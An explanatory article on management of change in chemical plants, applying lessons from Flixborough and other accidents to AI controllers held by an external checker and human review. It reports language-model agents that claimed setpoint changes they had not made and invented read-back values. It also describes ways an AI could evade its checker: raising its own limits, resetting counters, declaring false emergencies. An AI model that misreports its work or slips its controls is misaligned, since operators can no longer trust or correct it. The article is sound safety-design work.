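Unlike the Nimrod leaks, this change was noticed in 2002 by an employee, who predicted that the higher temperature would speed up corrosion. Over ten years, staff recommended at least six times that management inspect the piping more thoroughly or use a better steel, but management did not do so for the section that failed. Chevron had also reviewed its new crude oils, but CSB found that those reviews did not analyse this kind of corrosion. A review can therefore miss slow effects if nobody in it asks about them.

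### Putting a time on the range

AIChE's *Several Small Changes Can Add Up to a Big Problem* tells readers never to make a change, however small it seems, without following the management-of-change procedure. This is good advice for equipment and procedures. In the case it describes, staff had not resumed recirculating acrylic acid to the top of a tank that had no temperature indicator, the acid heated itself, and a runaway reaction began. But for setpoints, following the advice literally would send all twenty of the AI's moves to review, and the reviewers would probably approve each one, since a 0.2 °C change is harmless.

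It would be better to review the total once. The engineers can add their assumption to the range, for example by allowing up to 85 °C but no more than 876 hours a year (a tenth of the year) above 82 °C. The AI can use those hours whenever they are worth most, and software can keep count. Running above 82 °C for longer than that is then a modification, because it departs from a condition in the design basis. If the engineers find that the lining can withstand 85 °C all year, they can remove the limit on hours, and holding the reactor at 84 °C is then routine.

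Nobody will think of every slow effect in advance, so sites also need to check for them later. Goff and colleagues recommend tracking trends and having people from outside the site review it periodically, since staff may have grown used to the problem. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* sets out a method for this kind of review.

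Some effects of a change appear far from the plant. *It All Adds up* (Kerin, 2022) describes a small aircraft that lost power just after take-off in Australia in 1999. Investigators traced the problem to a series of changes in how a refinery made the aircraft's fuel, and the episode grounded up to 5,000 aircraft. An optimiser that measures only the plant's yield would not detect such a fault.

### Flixborough

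The best-known temporary change in the chemical industry was a length of pipe fitted in 1974 at a plant in Flixborough, in the north of England. The plant made the raw material for a type of nylon. Cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed through six reactors in a row at 155 °C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm². The official inquiry's report, the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), explains what happened next.

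On 27 March, staff found a leak in reactor 5, and by the next morning they had found a crack about six feet long. At a meeting that day, they decided to remove the reactor, connect reactors 4 and 6 with a pipe, and restart. The plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April.

The openings in the reactors were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the pipe needed a bend in the middle, and it had flexible bellows at both ends. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Staff calculated that the pipe could carry the flow and checked that a straight pipe could hold the pressure, but nobody did the pressure calculation for a bent one. The pressure pushed on the bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes, and because the two ends were at different heights, the forces were out of line and tended to turn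 the pipe. The bellows manufacturer said in its guide not to use two bellows out of line without adequate support for the pipe, but nobody consulted the guide.

The finished pipe passed a leak test at 9 kg/cm², below the 11 kg/cm² at which the plant's safety valves opened. A strength test to the British Standard would have used a pressure above 11 kg/cm². The inquiry concluded that such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so prevented the disaster.

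The works engineer had left early in the year, and the company had not yet replaced him. No mechanical engineer on site had the qualifications and authority to deal with an unusual problem. An outside engineer was available to advise, but nobody asked him about the pipe. According to the inquiry, the people at the meeting thought they were dealing with "a routine plumbing job".

The pipe lasted two months. It gave way on the afternoon of Saturday 1 June, releasing a cloud of cyclohexane that exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, injured 36 others on the site, and damaged 1,821 houses.

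The inquiry did not blame the operators. It found that the pressure and temperature that day were higher than the pipe had been exposed to before, but no higher than careful operators could be expected to permit. That morning the pressure had reached 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm², slightly above the target. This would have been harmless on the original plant, where the safety valves would have prevented any serious excess, but the new pipe could break before they opened. An AI that kept within the old limits would have been no safer, because those limits no longer matched the plant.

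Some people blamed a fire at a nearby 8-inch pipe instead, and The National Archives still lists the fire as a possible cause. The inquiry rejected the theory because it depended on a chain of improbable events. Even if the theory were true, the bent pipe should have had a design review.

### The same review, plus an end date

According to Sandia National Laboratories, a temporary change needs the same documentation, review and authorisation as a permanent one. The site also authorises it only for a fixed period, then returns the plant to its original state.

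An end date can't replace the review of a temporary change. The Flixborough inquiry noted that the disaster could have happened at any time after the pipe went in, so a three-month limit would not have helped. An end date matters when a review accepted a risk only because it was brief. A day's bypass of the reactor's trip, for example, adds far less risk than a month's. If a site approves one day and then extends it 29 times, it has accepted a risk that nobody reviewed.

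Goff and colleagues report that temporary repairs offshore can become long-term ones, and show a scaffolding pole directly in front of a nozzle meant to spray a pressure vessel during a fire. *Management of Change*, by the insurance broker Marsh, gives the site three options when a temporary change reaches its time limit: review and extend it, treat it as permanent, or reverse it. If nobody decides, the site should reverse the change by default, or stop that part of the plant if the change can't be reversed while it runs.

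Someone also has to check that the original state has been restored. Suppose the site approves a week's trial at 87 °C, and an engineer raises the AI's maximum target to 87 °C and the alarm from 90 to 91 °C to allow it. A week later the target is back at 80 °C and the trial looks finished, but both limits may still be at their trial values. The engineer should read them from the controller rather than rely on a signed form. Software can restore the old values automatically, but it can't undo physical changes, such as a clamp fitted to a pipe.

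### Improvising in an unusual situation

The third kind of hidden modification may involve no new equipment or limits. The CSB safety bulletin *Management of Change* (2001) describes two accidents in which staff used ordinary actions to deal with an unusual situation.

The first was at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in November 1998. The refinery turned heavy oil into solid coke in tall vessels called drums. A storm cut the power when one drum was about 7% full, and the site had no steam for about 12 hours. By then the oil in the feed pipe had begun to solidify, so operators could not cool the drum in the usual way. The site had no written procedure for a partly filled drum, although a team had recommended one after a similar problem in 1996.

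Staff left the drum to cool overnight. The next day its outer sensors read about 230 °F (110 °C), compared with 800 °F (427 °C) for a typical full drum. The supervisor and operators met without an engineer and concluded that the drum would be safe to open after they applied some steam. When they opened the bottom of the drum, about 37 hours after the power failed, hot vapour came out and caught fire, killing six people.

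Only the material near the wall had cooled. CSB says a heat calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks, and a crude version takes one line. Heat takes roughly L²/α to travel a distance L through a solid, where α is about 10⁻⁷ m²/s for a material like tar. For an assumed half-metre of tar, that is

0.5² ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

The second accident, a month earlier, was at CONDEA Vista's detergent-chemicals plant in Baltimore. After a change of catalyst, sludge blocked the bottom outlet of a reactor. A chemist found that a sample gave off heat and gas in water, but he and an engineer recommended adding a lot of water quickly to absorb the heat. The temperature seemed to settle and both men went home, but the sensor was in a stagnant pipe and its reading was inaccurate. A shift supervisor then suggested a short burst of steam, and the process supervisor agreed by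 telephone. The one-line written instruction did not specify a short burst, so the night shift applied steam continuously. Within minutes the reactor exploded, injuring four people.

Technical staff did take part in Baltimore, so expertise alone was not enough. They considered water, and the steam came later. Both plants also used steam routinely, but its effect depended on what was in the vessel, so a controller's permission to open a steam valve shouldn't carry over to a vessel in an unknown state.

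CSB concluded that management of change should cover abnormal situations, changes to procedures and departures from standard operating conditions, as well as new equipment. It quotes CCPS advice that anyone planning such a departure should explain the reason, the hazards, the precautions and how long it will last, and get approval from a suitable level of management. CSB also says that a more structured approach could have prevented both accidents. That is plausible for Equilon, where the missing calculation was simple, but less certain for Baltimore, where a reviewer might have accepted the same misleading temperature.

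### Emergency changes and protective actions

Some situations require a faster decision than those two did. CCPS, as quoted by Sandia, defines an emergency change as one where the time needed for the normal procedure could lead to an unacceptable safety hazard, a significant environmental or security incident, or "an extreme economic loss". The site must already have a shortened procedure for these changes. It requires at least verbal approval from line management, often the plant manager, and a record of that approval. The site then tells everyone affected and puts the change through the normal review as soon as possible.

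A protective action, such as stopping the reactor's catalyst feed, needs no further approval because engineers have already defined the safe state it moves the plant towards and analysed the route to it.

| Proposed action on the invented reactor | What it is | Approval before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the catalyst feed when the temperature reaches 90 °C | Protective action | None, because the design review covered it |
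| Shut down by the written procedure after a pump fails | Protective action | None |
| Connect a fire hose to the jacket because the normal cooling and the shutdown have both failed | Emergency change | Verbal, from the plant manager, with a full review afterwards |
| Raise the trip to 98 °C to keep running while someone repairs the pump | Ordinary modification | Full review |
| Put a clamp on a leaking water pipe for two weeks | Temporary change | Full review, with an end date |

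The fourth row is the most open to abuse because CCPS's wording on economic loss leaves room to call lost production an emergency. A plant that can shut down safely has time for a review, even if the lost production is expensive. A site should probably restrict the emergency route to cases where the plant can't reach an approved safe state, and let only a person declare an emergency. Otherwise, an AI rewarded for output would have an incentive to declare emergencies unnecessarily.

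Protective actions also need precise definitions, because closing the same valves in a different order may trap hot liquid or stop the stirring too early. An AI that invents its own shutdown sequence is departing from the defined action, even if the sequence is meant to make the plant safe.

### Does review cost lives?

Operators can trip the plant without asking anyone, so for most urgent actions they need not fear that people will die while someone looks for a signature. In the cases above, staff had at least a day to consult an engineer, and at Flixborough the reactors were already shut down.

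Protective actions can come too late for reasons unrelated to review. At Richmond, employees were still trying to find the source of a leak when the pipe ruptured, according to Safety+Health's *Report examines cause of Chevron hydrocarbon release*. At Flixborough, operators could lower the pressure by venting gas, but this used up scarce nitrogen. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* says the shortage would tend to discourage venting. A controller that loses reward for every shutdown would have a similar incentive to avoid shutting down.

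The objection still holds in rare cases, such as when the approved actions have failed, the plant manager doesn't answer, and the fire hose is the only idea left. The person on the spot should then use it, and the site's emergency procedure should include that instruction. Giving an AI the same freedom is harder to justify, because a plant with failed cooling and a failed trip is probably unlike anything in its tests. The AI can immediately suggest the hose to the operator, which takes a few seconds. If the hose works, the later review should consider installing a permanent backup water supply and adding it to the approved protective actions, so that later shifts can use it without calling anyone.

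## How an automated system can sort its own proposed actions

A site can sort an AI's proposals with a small conventional program, called the checker here, placed between the AI and the plant. The checker either carries out a command, refuses it, or holds it and sends it to a person. It needs no AI of its own, because it mostly compares numbers with a list that engineers have approved.

### The checks in order

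Suppose the AI on the invented reactor proposes to write 81 °C to TC-101.SP, the address of the target temperature. The checker works through six steps.

1. It identifies the exact address, the value and the unit. If it can't read any of these, it holds the command and escalates it.
2. It looks for the address on the list of items that the AI may write. If the address isn't on the list, it escalates the command.
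3. It compares the value with the approved range, 75 to 85 °C. It escalates anything outside the range, because running there would be a modification.
4. It checks the size of the step, the time since the last move and the total movement that day. If the step is too big or too soon, it refuses the command and returns the reason, so that the AI can send a smaller or later one. If the AI has used up the day's movement, it escalates the command.
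5. It checks that the plant is in the condition the engineers assumed when they approved the range, and that no operator has changed the target recently. If either check fails, or a reading is missing, it escalates the command.
6. It writes the value, reads it back, and records the command and the result.

When the checker refuses or escalates a command, the old target stays in place. If the AI proposes 87 °C, the checker shouldn't substitute 85 °C, the nearest permitted value, because the plant would then move to a target that neither the AI nor an engineer had chosen.

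In the third step, the way a range check is programmed can determine whether it catches a failed calculation. Such a calculation often produces a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and a program treats any claim that NaN is above or below a number as false. A checker that rejects values above 85 or below 75 would therefore let NaN through, while one that accepts only values between 75 and 85 would stop it.

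For the fourth step, the site might allow 1 °C per move, 30 minutes between moves and 3 °C of movement a day. The wait gives each move time to take effect. If the yield responds to a new temperature with a time constant of an hour, then after ten minutes the AI has seen only

1 − e^(−10/60) ≈ 15%

of the effect, and may conclude that it needs to move again. The wait also limits the AI to 48 moves a day. The cooling valve that wore out in 69 days at 1,440 reversals a day would now last at least 100,000 ÷ 48 ≈ 2,083 days, or nearly six years. The daily total has to count moves in both directions, since a target that alternates between 79.5 and 80.5 °C has almost no net movement.

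The fifth step is easy to leave out because it needs information about the plant as well as the command. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes such a check for a particle detector at CERN. Before running a pre-approved command, the software would compare the command's preconditions with the current state of the equipment and block the command if, for example, there was a conflicting alarm. On the reactor, the conditions would include normal cooling, an approved catalyst dose and temperature sensors that agree. The checker should measure the flow of cooling water instead of relying on the pump's "running" signal, because the motor can turn even when the impeller is broken.

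The sixth step includes reading the value back because an accepted command may have had no effect. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that writes recipes for a coating machine. The machine accepted one wrongly formatted command, then discarded it without a log entry, so the agent treated a power supply as on when it was off. A lost connection can cause the opposite mistake, because the machine may have carried out a command even though its reply never arrived. If the reactor's AI then resends "raise by 1 °C", the target may rise by 2 °C. Resending "set to 81 °C" is safe because the target stays at 81 °C.

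### Four proposals on the reactor

In this example, the reactor has two cooling pumps, the engineers approved the range with both pumps running, and one pump alone provides 70% of normal cooling.

| Proposal | Address on the list? | Value and pace | Plant condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the target from 80 to 81 °C | Yes | Pass | Pass | Carry out |
| Move the target from 80 to 87 °C | Yes | Above 85 °C | Not reached | Escalate |
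| Move the target from 80 to 81 °C with one pump out of service | Yes | Pass | Fail | Escalate |
| Raise the AI's own maximum from 85 to 88 °C | No | Not reached | Not reached | Escalate |

The first move raises the share of the cooling in use from 67% to 70%, and nobody needs to look at it.

The second proposal breaks two rules because it is outside the range and its 7 °C step is too large. The checker tests the range first because testing the step first would prompt the AI to take smaller steps, and the AI might climb to 85 °C before the range check flagged 87 °C. The checker passes the proposal on because an engineer may still decide that 87 °C is a good idea.

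The third proposal is the same command as the first, but with one pump the reaction at 81 °C needs

2^0.1 ÷ (0.7 × 1.5 × 61/60) ≈ 100%

of the cooling. A checker that looked only at the command would carry it out. Holding the move doesn't make the plant safe either, because at 80 °C the reaction already uses 95% of what one pump can provide. The site's written procedure for a lost pump still applies, and nobody should wait for the reviewer before following it. If the engineers have also analysed running on one pump, the list can contain a second range for that condition, perhaps 75 to 78 °C. The AI could then lower the target to 78 °C without asking.

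The fourth proposal is a request for more permission. The AI can write it and attach the yield data and a cooling calculation, but somebody else has to approve it and change the list. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) divides the work similarly for an agent that runs laboratory experiments. The agent can prepare forms for a person to submit, and can run a series of experiments once a person has approved the method, samples and budget. It can't approve the series, exceed the budget or alter the record of its own actions.

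### Why the checker must be separate from the AI

In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) advise against relying on the simpler approach of putting the rules in the AI's instructions and asking it to escalate when appropriate. The researchers, who work at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, argue that instructions are not enforceable limits because a model may misread or misapply them. An AI's mistakes about the plant and about sorting are also likely to occur together. If it wrongly treats 87 °C as harmless, it will probably also classify the move as routine.

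Du and colleagues recommend putting a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway makes every channel read-only except the few a task needs. This restriction holds whatever program the agent runs, and changing the agent's code can't remove it. Penkov and colleagues also put the limits outside the agent, in the machine's control application, though they point out that nobody has deliberately tried to break them.

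The AI must not be able to edit the list or the limits, because it could then raise a limit before exceeding it. For example, it could raise its maximum to 88 °C and then set the target to 87 °C, and the checker would accept both writes. The AI also must not be able to change less obvious items, such as the clock and the counter behind the daily total. If it can reset the counter to zero by restarting the checker, it can exceed the daily limit. The list is part of the plant's configuration, so engineers should change it only through management of change.

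A capable AI may notice things that a list doesn't cover, such as an odd vibration in the pump data. The site can use that ability by letting the AI escalate an action that the checker would have passed, but the AI can't pass an action that the checker would have held.

### A test on a dry-room plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested a similar arrangement on real equipment at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, as in the dry rooms some factories need. A rotating wheel of moisture-absorbing material dries the air to a frost point near −40 °C, and a chiller and heaters control its temperature. Several research groups use the plant daily.

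Language-model agents could change the plant's setpoints by only one path. Software on that path, which ran the same code every time, made four checks in order:

- whether the setpoint was on the list for that run
- whether the value was in the permitted range
- whether a person had written to the plant recently
- whether the change met the plant's rules for automated changes, which cover absolute limits, step size, hourly and cumulative movement, and a waiting time

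It then wrote the value, read it back and recorded the command. It recorded refused commands too.

Each run gave the agent one goal and one permitted setpoint. In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C, and could set the humidity target between 3% and 7%. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, within a band of 0.3 to 0.9 °C, and could set the supply-air temperature between 15 and 21 °C. The agent had to learn from the refusals which setpoint it could use and what the limits were. Most runs used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and some used the closed model gpt-5.6-sol.

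The agents reached the band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs also succeeded, taking about an hour. The other two started with the chamber still warm from daytime experiments, so they don't show whether the goal was achievable.

The agents sent 61 commands to the safety software, which refused 25 of them.

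| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water setpoint, not permitted in that run | 11 |
| Drying-wheel setpoint, not permitted in that run | 3 |
| Fan setpoint, not permitted in that run | 1 |
| Over the cumulative limit | 9 |
| Step too large | 1 |

An agent informed of its limits would probably have a refusal rate lower than 41%. Some of the refused commands were reasonable. The plant's documentation recommends adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air, which may be why the agents repeatedly proposed it. Joo and Kim describe no route for sending a refused command to a person, so an engineer would have learned of the suggestion only by reading the log.

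The cumulative limit conflicted with the goal. It let the supply air temperature move by 3 °C, which would warm the chamber by about 0.5 °C, but the agent's target was 0.6 °C. In one run the agent kept requesting more movement until five refusals in a row ended the run. The same stopping rule would suit the reactor, with the operator taking over the loop after the fifth consecutive refusal.

Most worryingly, in at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they hadn't made. One agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with invented read-back values. When it detected that the setpoint hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant. The share of factual claims with no support in the data the agent had just seen ranged from 24% to 68% per run with GLM-5.2 and from 4% to 19% with gpt-5.6-sol.

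An agent with better information about the plant still needs a checker. In a separate part of the study, which replayed old plant records, giving the models a structured description of the plant helped them avoid the most plausible mistake in 80.2% of trials, up from 60.5%. But Joo and Kim observe that an agent tries to adjust every setpoint that its knowledge connects to its goal.

This is good evidence that a simple checker can limit the harm from ordinary mistakes, though it comes from 14 runs on one plant. No person sent commands to the plant during any run, so the check for recent human changes never had to block an action. The checks as described also don't cover the state of the equipment, so they might not have caught the reactor's missing pump.

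### A backup controller that can take over

A checker acts only when a command arrives, so it would not have responded to a pump failure during those three hours without a command. Run-time assurance fills this gap by monitoring the state of the plant. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes its best-known form, the Simplex architecture. A complex, unverified controller runs the system, and control switches to a simple backup that engineers can verify when the system approaches an unsafe region.

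*GURU* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Sha and reports its later use in flight control and spacecraft. The usual argument for the idea is that testing is never complete. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), no design-time evidence can guarantee that a system with learned parts will behave only in ways its designers anticipated.

The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. On the reactor, a backup that opens the cooling valve fully can lower the temperature only while

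dose × 2^((T − 80)/10) < c × (T − 20)/60,

where c is 1.5 with both pumps running and 1.05 with one.

| Condition | The backup works below about |
|---|---|
| Standard catalyst dose, both pumps | 88 °C |
| 1.2 times the standard dose, both pumps | 84 °C |
| Standard dose, one pump | 81 °C |

Switching at a fixed 86 °C would be early enough in the first condition but too late in the others. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this problem on mobile robots by recalculating the safe region as conditions change. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults. They also note that this caution limits the complex controller to the region from which the backup is known to recover.

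A backup can keep the reactor running at a lower temperature when the AI has made a poor choice. It doesn't replace the checker or the trip, which still shuts the reaction down if the backup fails.

### AI that already controls equipment

In *Agentic AI in OT* (2026), Krans and Idzikowski, two engineers at a company that builds industrial systems, say that most industrial agents still only monitor and recommend. They expect agents that rewrite control logic without human help to take much longer to arrive.

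Cooling is further along. In 2016, Google claimed a 40% cut in the energy used to cool its data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says critics faulted that claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The same paper cites a 2025 report of 14–21% energy savings in a working data centre, from a controller that learned from recorded data instead of experimenting on the plant. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) still describes this kind of control as in its early stages in production-scale data centres.

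A checker needs to distinguish limits on what the AI sends from limits on later sensor readings. Software can guarantee the first kind, but can only predict whether the second will hold. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 trial in which an AI ran the cooling of two commercial buildings under both kinds of limit. If no action looked safe, the existing controller took over. The reactor's checker can likewise guarantee that the target temperature never exceeds 85 °C, but not that the actual temperature never does.

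Some evidence also supports correcting an AI's actions from outside instead of relying only on training. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that one such method led to far fewer temperature violations than penalising violations during training. The method also first trained the AI to imitate an existing controller, so the correction may not account for all of the difference.

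Particle accelerators provide the clearest cases with language models. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at the Advanced Light Source in California, whose control system has more than 230,000 variables. A physicist asked in plain English for an experiment that moves the machine's adjustable magnets through their recent range and measures the beam at 30 positions. The agent wrote and ran the scripts, cutting preparation from several hours to a few minutes. An operator must approve all write access, but one approval can cover a script with dozens of moves, so the operator is approving a plan. This is practical for an hour-long experiment. The paper describes a single demonstration, so it gives no failure rate.

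Du and colleagues at Argonne describe control software that runs one operation at a time. If an agent tries to move a motor during a scan, the software rejects the command. But it can't detect an operator moving the same motor by another route, so they recommend a common lock that every person and program must hold before changing anything. The software also leaves human approval to whichever agent program calls it, and a program without an approval step will move the hardware without review. They advise tying each approval to a particular target, change and set of conditions, and checking it again just before execution. If an engineer approves the change to 81 °C at 9:00 and a pump stops at 9:20, the change shouldn't go ahead at 9:30.

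### Guidance on what an AI may decide

Nine government agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) on 3 December 2025. Following it is voluntary. Four of its points bear on sorting:

- Sites should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.
- If AI is actively updating control logic, the site should use safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to create points where a person intervenes.
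- If AI only makes recommendations, the site can put them through its existing change management process.
- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

The first point uses the word "limit", so it does not rule out an AI that moves a target within an approved range. Under the guidance, sites should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. On the reactor, that could mean going back to the basic controller and the last target an operator entered, if that target is still safe.

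The third point makes most sense for recommendations that would modify the plant, such as the request for a maximum of 88 °C.

A language model can propose a command and explain it, but a conventional program should probably decide whether the command goes to human review. If a command is classed as routine, no person will look at it before it runs, so the classification is a safety decision whenever the command could do harm.

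In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) suggest a way to decide how much freedom an AI should have. They rate each system from C1 to C5 for what it can do and from A1 to A5 for what the company allows it to do. At A2 the AI only recommends actions. At A3 it acts under supervision, and each action needs human approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard. At A4 it pursues a goal within fixed constraints, and nobody approves the individual steps. Capability sets the highest permission level that reviewers may consider, and they choose a lower one if the risk is unacceptable.

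The company runs two deployed systems one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4, but runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other is only allowed to make recommendations to oil-field engineers. Neither sends commands to a plant, and Zheng and colleagues give no error rates, so these examples don't show how well the scheme works.

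The separation is useful because it stops a good test result from automatically becoming a permission. But a single level is too coarse for the reactor's AI, which needs something like A4 for changing the target temperature within its range and A2 for changing tuning constants. Zheng and colleagues also give an agent that executes commands on a chemical process as an example of irreversible action. Draining a vessel is irreversible, but the AI can usually undo a move from 80 to 81 °C. A list that gives each address its own permission can reflect this difference.

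### Errors that the rules miss

The most serious error is a permitted write with an effect that nobody has analysed. Suppose that a new batch of catalyst is 30% more active than usual. The dose still reads 1.0, both pumps are running, and the AI raises the target from 80 to 83 °C in three permitted steps. Every check passes, but at 83 °C the reaction needs

1.3 × 2^0.3 ÷ (1.5 × 63/60) ≈ 102%

of the cooling.

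Adding catalyst activity to the list of conditions would prevent this case but not a case with a different unlisted cause. It is better for the checker to measure a consequence that many causes share. At 80 °C the reaction would be using 87% of the cooling instead of the usual 67%, which the checker could estimate from the flow and warming of the jacket water. Scaling that figure to 81 °C gives 91%, which is above the engineers' 90% limit, so the checker would hold the first step even without data on the catalyst.

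Some effects don't show up in any measurement the checker could make in time. Penkov and colleagues say that their safety software has no model of the coating process, so a recipe can pass every check and still produce a poor mirror. The layer spacing of their agent's first scored mirror was 20% off target, against a limit of 3%. Two rounds of measurement and correction brought the error below 1%. A bad mirror wastes some material and machine time, but the consequences of a bad batch in the reactor are too serious for this kind of trial and error.

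Effects can also be delayed. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that existing safety filters for vehicles mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, rather than whether a permitted command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission. Wear on the reactor's lining is a similar problem, and the checker can prevent it only if an engineer thought to limit the hours above 82 °C.

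The checker can also have wrong information about the current state of the process, so, like the alarm and the trip, it needs its own temperature sensor. If a new control system records temperatures in different units, or reuses an old address for another loop, the checker will apply correct limits to a misinterpreted reading or to the wrong loop. Any change to the control system should therefore include a check of the list.

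An AI can also affect the plant without sending a command. It can recommend 87 °C to an operator, who may enter that value by hand through a screen the checker doesn't cover. The ordinary setpoint limits should still reject it, which is a good reason to apply them to people as well as software. An AI can also report that it has lowered a temperature when it hasn't, as the dry-room agents did. The operator's screen should therefore show the target and the last accepted command from the checker's own log, next to anything the AI writes about them.

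## Why doubtful cases go to review, and what that costs

The checker escalates a command whenever it can't show that the command is routine. Many of the commands it holds would have done no harm, so this default needs a justification. The usual one has four premises:

1. Skipping a review that was needed can cost far more than holding one that wasn't.
2. The controller often lacks the design information it would need to judge.
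3. Some effects can't be reversed.
4. A reviewer can catch part of what the controller misses.

Each premise is open to an objection, and some of the objections limit how far the default should go.

### Testing the premises

The first premise compares the two mistakes one at a time. A needless review takes some engineers a few hours, while the missing review at Flixborough contributed to 28 deaths. A plant manager could reply that needless reviews happen every week and disasters almost never do. If each review cost $2,000, an invented figure, a refinery with 2,000 cases a year would spend $4 million reviewing them. The manager is right that the size of the worst accident alone doesn't justify reviewing everything, because the chance of the accident matters too.

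The reactor's lower temperature limit illustrates the second premise. Suppose the AI proposes a target of 72 °C, below the approved minimum of 75 °C, because a cooler reaction seems less likely to run away. The reaction at 72 °C is slower than at 80 °C by a factor of 2^(−0.8) ≈ 0.57. If feed keeps arriving at the same rate, unreacted material builds up to about

1 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.7 times

its usual level, and if the temperature later rises, much of it can react at once. The engineers may have chosen 75 °C for exactly this reason, but the checker's list contains only the number.

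Giving the AI the design documents is worthwhile, and it may well find the reason for a limit faster than a person would, but the documents are often incomplete. In the NRC's *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (1997), agency staff acknowledged that nobody had enforced updates to nuclear plants' safety reports well enough to get every new analysis into them. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a guide for inspectors, warns that a word search of the safety report can miss indirect effects, such as a change in the conditions around other equipment. It adds that a good evaluation often draws on letters and analyses outside the report. An AI that had read the whole report could therefore still lack the relevant fact and might not detect the gap.

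The third premise can apply even when software can restore an old setpoint in a second, because restoring the setpoint may not undo what the change did to the plant. If a low temperature makes the product crystallise in an outlet pipe, restoring the setpoint doesn't clear the pipe. Reversal also helps only if somebody notices the problem before the damage is done. Waiting usually keeps the choice open, because a better yield will still be available next week. Some opportunities expire, such as cheap electricity tonight, but then the loss is one night's saving.

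Reversibility is still a good reason to treat some actions more leniently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government on software agents, suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. It would keep human review for actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, or that the system has low confidence about.

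A review can be useful without being reliable, so the fourth premise is not as weak as the cases in earlier sections make it look. In those cases, technical staff at Baltimore approved adding water to the sludge, and Boeing's leaders approved the larger MCAS limit. Review is still useful if it catches some mistakes that the controller would miss, and for that the reviewer needs a separate source of information. If the AI reports that the reactor is using 70% of its cooling and the reviewer checks only whether 70% is acceptable, both will be wrong whenever the figure is wrong. A reviewer who looks at the cooling-water flow might notice the error.

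### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is a harmful modification, r the share of such cases that a review catches, L the loss if one gets through, and C the cost of the review, including delay. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − r) × L, plus C. The review is therefore worthwhile when

p × r × L > C.

Suppose that a review takes eight hours of engineers' time at $150 an hour and delays an improvement worth $400 a day by two days. C is then $1,200 + $800 = $2,000. If a harmful change would cost $5 million and reviewers catch 80% of them, the site should escalate when p is above

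2,000 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000,000) = 0.05%,

or 1 in 2,000. If the reviewers are so overloaded that they catch only 10%, the threshold rises to

2,000 ÷ (0.1 × 5,000,000) = 0.4%.

All these figures are invented. The threshold depends heavily on L, so one rule for every doubtful action would be a poor fit.

| Plausible result of a mistake | Loss | Threshold if reviewers catch 80% | Threshold if they catch 10% |
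|---|---|---|---|
| A spoiled batch | $20,000 | 12.5% | 100% |
| A damaged reactor | $5 million | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| An explosion that kills people | $500 million | 0.0005% | 0.004% |

The AI can go ahead despite considerable doubt when the risk is a spoiled batch, but almost any doubt is enough reason to send an action to review when the risk is an explosion. Many people would also object to putting a price on deaths, and a site can avoid doing so by sending every action that could plausibly kill someone to review.

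The difficulty is that p is rarely known. A site might hope to learn it from experience, by counting how many escalated cases turn out to be harmful. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, it would need about

3 ÷ 0.0005 = 6,000

similar cases in a row without a harmful one. At Operational Sustainability's estimate of 200 to 2,000 cases a year, that takes between 3 and 30 years, and the cases would not be very similar anyway. An AI's own statement that it is 99.9% sure doesn't help much, because that leaves a 0.1% chance of harm, twice the threshold, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

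In practice, a site gets p low enough by analysis. Engineers who have worked through every temperature from 75 to 85 °C have a physical reason to think a move to 81 °C is harmless, so they don't need 6,000 trials. The formula is useful mainly for showing how small p has to be before someone can reasonably skip the review without such an analysis.

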